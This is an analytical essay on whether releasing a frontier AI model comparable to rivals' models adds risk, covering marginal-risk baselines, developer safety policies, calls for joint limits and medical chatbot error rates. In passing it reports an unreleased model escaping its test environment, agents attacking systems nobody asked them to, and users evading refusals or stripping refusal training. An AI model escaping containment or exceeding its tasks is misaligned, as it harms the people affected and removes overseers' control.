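# Does releasing an AI model comparable to rivals' models add risk or only divert use from them?

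## The claim and the assumptions behind it

Several companies sell AI models of roughly similar ability. When one of them considers releasing another, it can argue that the new model adds no danger if rivals already offer something equally capable and less carefully protected, because the people who use the new model would otherwise have used a riskier one. Critics of this substitution claim reply that a release does more than move users from one product to another.

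### From training to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. California's SB 53, the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, defines the term more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

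Training sets a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images and other data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

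The company can then keep the model for its own staff, who might use it to write code or do research. It can also sell access through a chat application or an interface that other firms' software can send requests to. In that case the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, stay on computers the company controls, so it can watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Or it can publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", which means anyone can download, run and alter it. Nobody can recall the copies once they are circulating.

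Release here means moving a model from internal use to selling access or publishing its weights. Internal use has its own risks, which remain if a developer withholds a release but keeps using the model. California law addresses internal use separately by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models.

Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from causing or assisting harm. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users, and protecting the weights against theft. None of these is fully effective. Users of closed models still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Users of an open-weight model can also remove the refusal training altogether, without the developer seeing. "Better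 safeguarded" is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on how a model is released as well as on the model itself.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

Suppose a company, A, sells a chatbot that a million people use. Each year one user in 10,000, or 100 people, comes to harm by following its bad medical advice. A second company, B, then releases a chatbot that does the same things but has better checks on medical questions, so only one user in 20,000 comes to harm each year. If 400,000 people switch from A to B and nothing else changes, A's chatbot harms 60 people a year and B's harms 20.

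Absolute risk is the total expected harm from one model or from all models together, which is 20 people injured for B's chatbot and 80 for the two chatbots combined. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between the world with a model and a baseline, the situation chosen for comparison. Against a baseline in which only A's chatbot exists, B's release has a marginal risk of minus 20. Against a baseline with no chatbots, B's product accounts for 20 injuries that would not have happened. Both figures are correct, so two sides can't settle a disagreement about a release's marginal risk until they use the same baseline.

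*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four baselines for AI models: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The claim that a release only diverts use from rivals' models needs the last of these. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses two broader categories, a "pre-AI" baseline with only the technology of about 2023 and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It warns that under a post-AI baseline, every new model can look safe next to the last one while the risk from all of them together becomes unacceptable.

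California's legislators ruled out part of the post-AI baseline. Their definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes danger from information that is already public in much the same form, but only if the public source is something other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website as the existing source, but not a rival's chatbot.

### The four premises

Written out as an argument, the substitution claim rests on four premises.

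1. A rival's model with the same abilities is already available.
2. The new model is better safeguarded than the rival's.
3. The new model's users would otherwise have used the rival's model.
4. The release changes nothing else that matters.

If all four assumptions hold, total risk falls by the harm that the diverted users avoid, which in the chatbot example means 20 fewer people harmed a year.

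"The same abilities" in premise 1 has to include the abilities that lead to harm, and similar average scores on general tests do not show that two models share those. Williams and colleagues point out that two models with slightly different strengths may also do more damage together than either could alone. "Already available" matters just as much, because a developer may be tempted to count models that it expects rivals to release soon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it reasons that its competitors will.

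Premise 2 compares a developer's own safeguards, which it knows well, with its rivals' safeguards, which it mostly has to infer. The premise also has to hold for the particular harm in question. For example, a filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't protect someone who gets bad advice about a medicine.

The third premise is about what people would have done if the model had not been released, and the people who matter differ from one harm to another. Anyone who asks a chatbot about symptoms might get a bad answer, so every user who moves to a safer product reduces that risk. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack has little reason to move to a chatbot that refuses, so a safer release may draw away the harmless users and leave the dangerous ones where they were. It would still prevent some misuse, because not every would-be attacker knows which model is the most permissive,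 and some simply use the best-known one.

Economists who study competition would measure premise 3 with the diversion ratio, the share of a new product's use that would otherwise have gone to a given existing product. In its pure form, the premise assumes a ratio of 100 per cent for the riskier rival. The obvious objection is that some of the use is market expansion, meaning use that would not otherwise have taken place on any model. Examples are use by a first-time user or by a firm that automates a task it would have left to its staff. However good the safeguards are, this use brings some harm that nobody would otherwise have suffered. Multihoming, the use of several developers' models by the same person, firm or application, can also limit diversion. A programmer who subscribes to both chatbots and puts every question to each does not use the riskier one any less.

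### Five objections to the fourth premise

Premise 4 covers everything a release might do apart from serving its users. Critics have five main effects in mind.

- Acceleration: a strong release prompts rivals to bring forward their next models, so that dangerous abilities arrive sooner and with less testing.
- More capable actors: the world gains one more organisation able to build dangerous systems, with its own chances of an accident and its own weights for someone to steal.
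- Diffusion: others learn from the released model and copy its abilities, among other ways by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities.
- Investment: revenue and attention draw money into the industry and pay for larger training runs.
- Sharper race incentives: a close competitor shrinks everyone's lead, which makes it costlier for any developer to slow down for the sake of safety.

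All five effects could occur even if all of B's 400,000 users had switched from A and were safer as a result. They come from the actions of investors, copyists, thieves and A's managers, whom a count of users leaves out. They are therefore objections to premise 4, not premise 3.

They are also somewhat plausible at first sight. On diffusion, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have transferred advanced abilities to other models using as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, and that this works even when the leading model's weights are secret. Writers at Lawfare, a legal analysis site, argue that racing ahead often speeds up competitors because others copy AI knowledge so quickly. On investment, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of firms racing towards artificial general intelligence,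 in which giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival date forward.

The second objection, about more capable actors, is the hardest to explain in terms of diverted use. In *marginal risk is bs*, the AI researcher David Krueger imagines a laboratory so careless with viruses that it has a one per cent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that a second laboratory is equally careless does not make the first one's conduct acceptable. The second laboratory also does not reduce the danger from the first, because a laboratory leak has no customers to divert. Loss of control of an AI system may be similar. Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model carries a one per cent chance of such an event, two could double it, though this is an upper estimate. Krueger concedes that adding the risks together overstates the danger, because a catastrophe that either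 system would have caused can happen only once, and because developers who use similar methods are likely to fail together or not at all.

Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that by the time a company decides whether to release a model, it has already trained the model and hired the people, so the extra capable actor exists whether or not the product goes on sale. Critics can answer that the company funded the training because it expected sales. The substitution claim therefore looks a good deal stronger for a single release than for the whole business of being a frontier developer.

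Premise 4 rests on the assumption that rivals will act as they would have without the release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes this explicit by defining a marginal risk analysis as one that takes account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If a release changes how fast or how carefully rivals proceed, part of the risk from their systems was avoidable and should be counted in the release's marginal risk.

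### Three versions of the claim

Some people who make the argument conclude that the release lowers total risk, others that it leaves total risk unchanged, and others that it raises total risk by too little to matter. All three conclusions need premise 1, since without a comparable rival model there is nothing to substitute for, but they differ in how strong the other premises must be.

| Version | Premise 2 (better safeguarded) | Premise 3 (diverted users) | Premise 4 (no other effects) |
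|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers total risk | Must hold | May fail in part, if the harm avoided exceeds the harm from new use | May fail in part, if other effects are smaller than the saving |
| Leaves it unchanged | Equal safeguards are enough | Must hold in full | Must hold in full |
| Raises it by too little to matter | Equal safeguards are enough | May fail slightly | May fail slightly |

The first version has a margin for error, because a real reduction in risk from diverted use can offset the risk from some new use and some side effects. Its defenders often support it with a different argument. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, since the least careful companies would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation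 has not yet arisen. The argument may be right, but it assumes that a developer's presence in the market changes a great deal, which contradicts premise 4. Anyone who counts the good side effects of staying in the market also has to count the bad ones.

The second version fails more easily because it has no such margin. If B's chatbot were only as safe as A's, the 400,000 switchers would leave the total at exactly 100 injuries, and a single new user would raise it. Williams and colleagues examined the similar case of a company that lowers its safeguards to match a weaker rival's. They found that misuse risk stays the same only if bad actors already know about the rival's risky model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They judged the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

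The third version is the most modest and the hardest to refute for any one release. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework uses similar language, saying the company may relax its safeguards after a rival's release only if doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It is hard to define what counts as meaningful, because a marginal increase can be small simply because the risk is already very high. A reply under Krueger's post gives an artificial example, in which each developer independently has an 80 per cent chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10 per cent chance of being safe. With two developers the chance of disaster is 86.4 per cent, which no one would accept, and a third developer raises it by less than three percentage points, to 89.28 per cent.

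Small increases in risk also add up, so a series of releases can matter even if each one adds too little to matter by itself. Krueger points out that if ten companies each raise the risk by one per cent in a month, the total rises by about ten per cent, and that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, calls this "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

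A company that misjudges the risk its model adds can quickly withdraw the model if it only sells access, but not if it has published the weights. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with existing models as the sole test for open-weight releases.

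## What developers and their critics say

Anthropic's warning about a lone pause comes from version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. The policy describes AI safety as a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone because total risk depends on many developers. No careful developer has yet had to choose between pausing and keeping up with reckless rivals, but Anthropic thinks such a choice is likely enough to prepare for.

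The warning is about pausing development, and withholding a release is a smaller step. A company can keep training and studying a model it does not sell, so it would not fall behind technically, at least not at once. It would lose revenue and customers, which help pay for the next model. The argument therefore supports a particular release only to the extent that the company needs the sales to stay at the frontier.

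### What Anthropic promises when it relies on marginal risk

The policy, which took effect in July 2026, leaves room for Anthropic to go ahead even when it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, on the ground that its own models add relatively little. If it justifies a decision partly in this way, it must address four further subjects in its risk report, a document it publishes every three to six months:

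- how its models' abilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and to press for regulation.

It also promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

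These disclosures cover only part of the substitution claim. Comparisons with competitors' models are relevant to premises 1 and 2, that a comparable rival model exists and that the new one has better safeguards. But the list doesn't require Anthropic to address premises 3 and 4 by estimating how many of its users would otherwise have used a rival's model or assessing whether its release would change what rivals do next.

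Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve risk reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors. These extra approvals make the marginal risk argument harder to use casually, but the company itself judges whether marginal risk played a major role. It guarantees an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need.

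Anthropic also promises that if it is clearly in the lead, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. This fits the substitution claim, because a release can't merely divert use from rivals' models if none are comparable. The promise applies only to highly capable models, meaning those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. A model also qualifies if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. Below that capability level, Anthropic could be months ahead of everyone else without having to delay under this clause, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

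### What the earlier policy allowed

Anthropic describes its previous policy, not quite accurately, as a commitment to bring its own models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, point out that the policy always had an escape clause. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The clause in the second version was broader, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The company's reason, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), was that "the incremental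 risk from Anthropic would be small".

Anthropic's policy already included the substitution claim as an exception, and the February 2026 rewrite changed the default. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not adopt similar ones. As Williams and Freund explain, it now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, and it warns that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether its promises about competitors apply. Under the old default it would have kept the strict safeguards in those cases, but now it goes ahead without them.

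There were reasons for the change besides competition. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause, which gave the company a reason not to admit it. The thresholds were also hard to apply. In announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But an extensive laboratory trial had not settled whether the risk was high. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it, particularly because they thought its risk reports and published list of safety goals would make the company more transparent. They also thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain promises it would not fulfil.

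OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 contains a similar exception. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI wrote these conditions for lowering safeguards, but they also work well as a test of when the substitution claim should count in favor of a release. Under them, a company could not cite a model that it only expects a rival to release. Its safeguards would also have to be stronger than the rival's, which rules out versions of the claim that require only equal safeguards. The weak point is the judgment about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself and which has to account for diverted users, new users and the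 reactions of rivals.

### The case for a safer developer at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders rest their case more on influencing other developers than on diverting users from them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company can change how the whole industry behaves by showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them. He calls this a "race to the top" and says explicitly that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

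He describes several ways this can happen. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Publishing detailed analyses of risk also helps the public oversee the industry. Amodei concludes that Anthropic could make the total risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist.

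The substitution claim is about a different comparison, between a world with a particular release and a world without it. Anthropic could make the world safer overall and still increase the danger by releasing one of its models.

There is some evidence of the influence that Amodei describes. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, and that some companies have since added filters for requests about biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and agree that these became a foundation for regulation. This is good evidence that the practice spread, but weaker evidence that Anthropic caused the spread, because governments were also pressing developers about AI safety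 at the time. Anthropic also reports that its thresholds did little to create agreement about how dangerous the models were, and that the US federal government has been slow to act.

It is also unclear how much of this influence depends on selling a model as good as the rivals' best. A company can publish a safety policy or a filtering method without such a model. But a laboratory with weak models and few customers would probably matter less to job candidates and legislators. It would also learn less about how people try to get round safeguards and have less money for safety research, though the revenue that funds this research also helps to pay for more capable models.

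Amodei admits to a "real tension", since the strategy works better for the leading company but being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company can still pull others upward to some extent without leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in order to run its race on safety, and so draws others into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's standard of safety is woefully inadequate, and especially because the company could set its example from second or joint first place.

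If both men are right about second place, they have given a fairly good argument for releasing a comparable model instead of a better one. A company that only matches its rivals would keep some of its influence and probably speed them up less than a leader would. But staying in second place is difficult. Mowshowitz recalls that he and many others had understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI abilities. By April 2026 he thought its models were clearly the frontier, and people were telling him that the company had never promised this. Amodei now writes of giving up parts of Anthropic's "commercial lead". Premise 1 can therefore hold for a company's early releases and fail for its later ones, even though the company justifies them all with the same strategy.

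### Objections to the safer developer

Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will treat its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding its new reports. Mowshowitz expects developers to use a worse rival as a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead whenever holding back would be expensive. If every company justifies its decisions by citing another, they may all end up copying the least careful one.

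A careful company can also become less careful to keep up with a reckless rival, for example by testing its models for two weeks instead of two months. It may still be the safer of the two, but the gap in safeguards is smaller, so users avoid less harm by switching to it.

Critics and defenders disagree most sharply about one company pausing alone. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which the company describes an unacceptably high risk and carries on. Defenders of the rewrite reply that a pause without convincing evidence of danger would look like a false alarm, and that rivals would gain the investors and recruits. They add that a company is more credible proposing a halt when it is ahead, because nobody can suspect it of wanting time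 to catch up.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also opposes binding promises because he thinks nobody knows enough yet to choose them wisely. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic should slow down just because it can't prevent the theft of its models' weights, even for models that could greatly speed up AI research. This seems to conflict with the claim that a release only diverts use from rivals' models. A thief who takes the weights gets the model without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies on its own computers, so better safeguards against misuse by customers would do little to limit what the thief does with it. Karnofsky could still be right that pausing would be worse, but only because of what rivals would do in the meantime, and nobody has much evidence about that.

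Williams and Freund also criticize Anthropic by accepting its reasoning. If the problem is one of collective action that only strong regulation can solve, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by early 2026.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, rejected the idea of working for safety from inside these companies, and in October 2026 he urged people who prioritise safety to leave them. How their departure would affect the substitution claim depends on what they achieve there. If they are the reason a company has better safeguards, losing them would weaken premise 2. If they mostly help it build models faster and look responsible, they strengthen the race that critics worry about. The case for a safer developer assumes that their effect on safeguards is larger than their effect on the race.

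### Calls for joint limits

During 2026, employees of AI companies increasingly asked for limits that would apply to every company. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They said that every company faces intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

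A month later, OpenAI did slow down alone. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its isolated testing environment, and that it was moving resources into safety. OpenAI says the pause, which also covered evaluation of its most capable models, hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The pause shows that a company can slow down alone despite competition. OpenAI kept selling models, though, and in September demand for GPT-6 Astra was so high that the company ran short of computing capacity.

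In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower growth in AI abilities. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
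3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Amodei said that the other steps needed coordination, and that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. His November essay turned the plan into principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

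On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what its makers intended, "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They did not say where the first threshold should lie or how a company would pass it.

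None of this directly contradicts the substitution claim. Suppose five companies offer equally dangerous models. If one withdrew its model, most of its users might move to the other four, and the danger would hardly change. If all five withdrew theirs, the danger would disappear. A company can therefore consistently say that its own release adds almost nothing and that everyone should stop releasing such models.

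However, the reasons people give for joint limits also support the race objection to premise 4. If each company is under pressure not to slow down, that pressure comes largely from the others' progress and products, so a release that closes the gap with a rival presumably adds to the pressure on that rival. Anthropic's warning about a lone pause supports the objection in the same way.

Calls for agreed limits also affect the baseline for marginal risk. Anthropic measures its marginal risk against the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose, but some of those risks are avoidable if companies could agree on limits. Opinions on whether they could agree have changed quickly. Mowshowitz's April article quotes Sam Bowman of Anthropic endorsing the view that voluntary slowdowns could no longer plausibly lead to a multilateral agreement. Five months later, the company's chief executive was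 proposing international coordination. Developers can reply that until there is an agreement, they have to deal with rivals as they are. That reply is fair for a release next month but less so for a plan covering several years, because a company's own conduct helps determine whether an agreement is possible.

Some of the dangers that motivated the proposals also don't involve customers. The model that escaped at OpenAI was unreleased, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Of everything in the companies' statements, these incidents most strongly support the objection about more capable actors. Like that objection, they are a reason against running a frontier company more than against releasing a finished model.

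A limit like the one Altman and Brockman propose would also leave open the question of comparable releases. It would hold back the leading companies, while those below the limit could keep improving until they reached it. More developers might then reach the same level, and each could say that its newest model was no more capable than the others. The limit would reduce the danger from ever more capable systems, but governments would still need to decide how many organisations should be able to build models at the limit, and with what protection.

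### Commercial interests

Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning shaping regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable because a limit that binds every company can preserve the leaders' position and spare them some of the cost of racing, and smaller firms may find it harder to afford the required tests and auditors. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

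OpenAI has faced a similar charge. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that at a staff meeting in September, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies. At about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing capacity. A company gives up less by pausing when it lacks the chips to serve its existing customers. The timing doesn't prove that this was the motive, since Siddiqui also mentions resignations, public warnings from former researchers and disclosures about AI agents breaking out of their test environments, any of which could explain Altman's interest.

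Altman's position suits OpenAI in other ways too. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman, replying to calls for slower development, supported shared standards and independent auditors but warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands. Both views may be sincere and correct, but together they favour a market with several strong competitors, including OpenAI.

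Senior Anthropic employees also have a personal conflict of interest. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that they gained public acceptance for their work by describing the old policy as binding, and that they are now worth tens of millions of dollars or more. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, agrees that Anthropic benefited greatly from the impression that it would pause if it could not meet its own safety conditions. Their criticism is more about trust than risk, but it affects how much weight to give Anthropic's newer promises, including its promise to delay if it takes a clear lead.

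The companies can point to decisions that put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused training, and Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

A company's claim that its release adds no risk may be true, but the claim alone is weak evidence because a company that wants to sell a model would make it either way. Amodei's admission that being ahead speeds up the field deserves more weight because it counts against his own company. But he doesn't say by how much, or whether a release that only matches rivals has the same effect. The effect of a matching release depends on which products people would otherwise have used and how rivals change their plans, and a company's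 statement of its reasons can't establish either.

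## Calculating whether diverted use lowers total harm

Many harms from AI happen only when somebody uses a model. For these harms, a formula gives the share of a new model's use that must be diverted from riskier rivals for the release to lower total harm. It does not cover dangers that grow with the number of developers rather than the number of customers.

### The formula

Let U be the new model's use in a year, counted in conversations, users or any other fixed unit. Each unit of that use causes some harm, h_new. The same unit would have caused h_rival on a rival's model and h_old on the developer's own older model. The share of U that would otherwise have gone to the rival is d_rival, the diversion ratio, and the share that would otherwise have gone to the older model is d_old. The release then changes total harm by

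U × (h_new − d_rival × h_rival − d_old × h_old)

The first term in the brackets is the harm the new model does. The other two are the harm its users avoid by not using the models they would otherwise have used. Any use outside the two shares is new use, which adds harm without offsetting any. A negative result means the release lowers total harm.

In the earlier example of two chatbots, all of B's users came from the rival, so d_rival is 1 and d_old is 0. The formula gives 400,000 × (1/20,000 − 1/10,000) = −20, or 20 fewer people harmed.

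Suppose that U is 100, h_new is 4, h_rival is 10 and h_old is 3. These numbers are invented, and the unit of harm is arbitrary. In this example, the new model causes much less harm per use than the rival's but slightly more than the one its developer already sells.

If all 100 units came from the rival, harm would fall by 600. If only some came from the rival and the rest were new use, each unit from the rival would avoid 10 units of harm, while all 100 units would cause 4 each. The release would therefore break even when 40 per cent of its use came from the rival. When no use comes from the older model, the break-even share is h_new divided by h_rival. To break even, a model half as harmful as its rival has to take half its use from that rival, and an equally harmful model has to take all of it.

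Existing customers also move to new models, which changes the result. Suppose that 10 per cent of the new model's use comes from the rival, 60 per cent comes from the developer's older model and 30 per cent is new. The new model causes 400 units of harm. Without the release, the diverted use would have caused 100 units on the rival's model and 180 on the older one. The release therefore raises total harm by 120 units, even though the new model is less than half as harmful per use as the rival's. If new use stayed at 30 per cent, about 27 per cent of the use would have to come from the rival for total harm to stay the same.

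The result depends heavily on h_old. If the older model caused 6 units of harm per use instead of 3, the same release would lower total harm by 60. Most of that reduction would come from replacing the developer's own product, and the developer might have achieved much of it by adding the new safeguards to the old model without releasing a new one.

Newer models are not always safer than the ones they replace. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, clinicians, students and engineers put 376 medical prompts to several versions of ChatGPT. They judged 25.8 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers inappropriate, compared with 16 per cent of GPT-4's and 20.4 per cent of the later GPT-4o's. Of the prompts that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately, 21.5 per cent got inappropriate answers from later versions. An upgrade can therefore make some users worse off even when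 the average improves.

The formula counts only the use that moves, but a release might also change how much harm the remaining use causes. Suppose the rival keeps 900 units of use, and competition leads it to test slightly less carefully, raising its harm per unit from 10 to 10.2. That adds 180 units of harm, more than the 120 in the example. If the rival instead copied the new model's safeguards and its harm per unit fell to 9.8, the release would prevent 180 units of harm. When the rival is much bigger than the new product, small changes in the rival's behaviour can affect total harm more than the users who switch.

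### Accidents

The formula works best for accidents, in which a model causes harm that nobody intended. Williams and colleagues expect accidents such as bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and damage to users' mental health to grow with the number of people exposed. That number is already large for health advice, since 32 per cent of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026).

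Rival chatbots' error rates on the same medical questions can stand in for harm per use. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026. Doctors who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer found major safety errors in 3.3 per cent of ChatGPT-5.5's answers, 6.0 per cent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 10.0 per cent of Grok 4.1's.

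*Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* reports much wider gaps between chatbots in advice about straightening teeth. Safety concerns arose in 15.0 per cent of ChatGPT's answers, 20.0 per cent of Claude's, 42.5 per cent of Copilot's and 62.5 per cent of Gemini's. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* reports rates of unsafe answers about diabetic nerve pain ranging from 5.0 per cent for ChatGPT to 15.0 per cent for the Chinese chatbot Doubao.

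The table treats the safer chatbot in each pair as a new release and the other as its rival. It shows what share of the new model's use would have to come from the rival to keep total errors from rising, assuming the rest is new use that replaces nothing harmful.

| Subject | "New" model (errors) | Rival (errors) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 (5 of 150) | Grok 4.1 (15 of 150) | 33% |
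| Breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 (5 of 150) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (9 of 150) | 56% |
| Orthodontics | ChatGPT (6 of 40) | Gemini (25 of 40) | 24% |
| Orthodontics | ChatGPT (6 of 40) | Claude (8 of 40) | 75% |
| Diabetic nerve pain | ChatGPT (3 of 60) | Doubao (9 of 60) | 33% |

The break-even share depends as much on which rival the users would have chosen as on how safe the new model is. It also varies by subject. ChatGPT made a little over half as many errors as Gemini on breathing problems but about a quarter as many on orthodontics, so a developer can't apply one ratio to all of its model's uses.

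The counts are also very small. Two more errors by ChatGPT-5.5 would have raised the first break-even share from 33 to 47 per cent. In the nerve pain study, the researchers could not detect a difference between the chatbots but warned that this did not show the chatbots were equally safe.

Error rates also depend on what people ask. Xiao and colleagues chose equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions, so a third described emergencies, presumably far more than in ordinary use. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, had five AI models score one model's answers for seven kinds of harm, and the share of potentially harmful answers ranged from 2.9 per cent on one set of medical questions to 13.4 per cent on another. In the formula, h_rival should therefore be the harm that the people who switch would have met on the rival's model, which may be quite different from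 the rival's average if they ask easier questions than those who stay.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa also cite an earlier finding that AI judges hardly agree on absolute scores. Two models' rates can therefore be compared fairly only if the same judges scored both. A developer that used its own test result for h_new and a published figure for h_rival might mostly be measuring the difference between two judges.

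#### From test errors to real harm

A chatbot that does well on a test may not help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and what they should do. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when given the scenarios directly, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. Some users left out important symptoms, some got misleading replies, and some didn't follow a correct suggestion.

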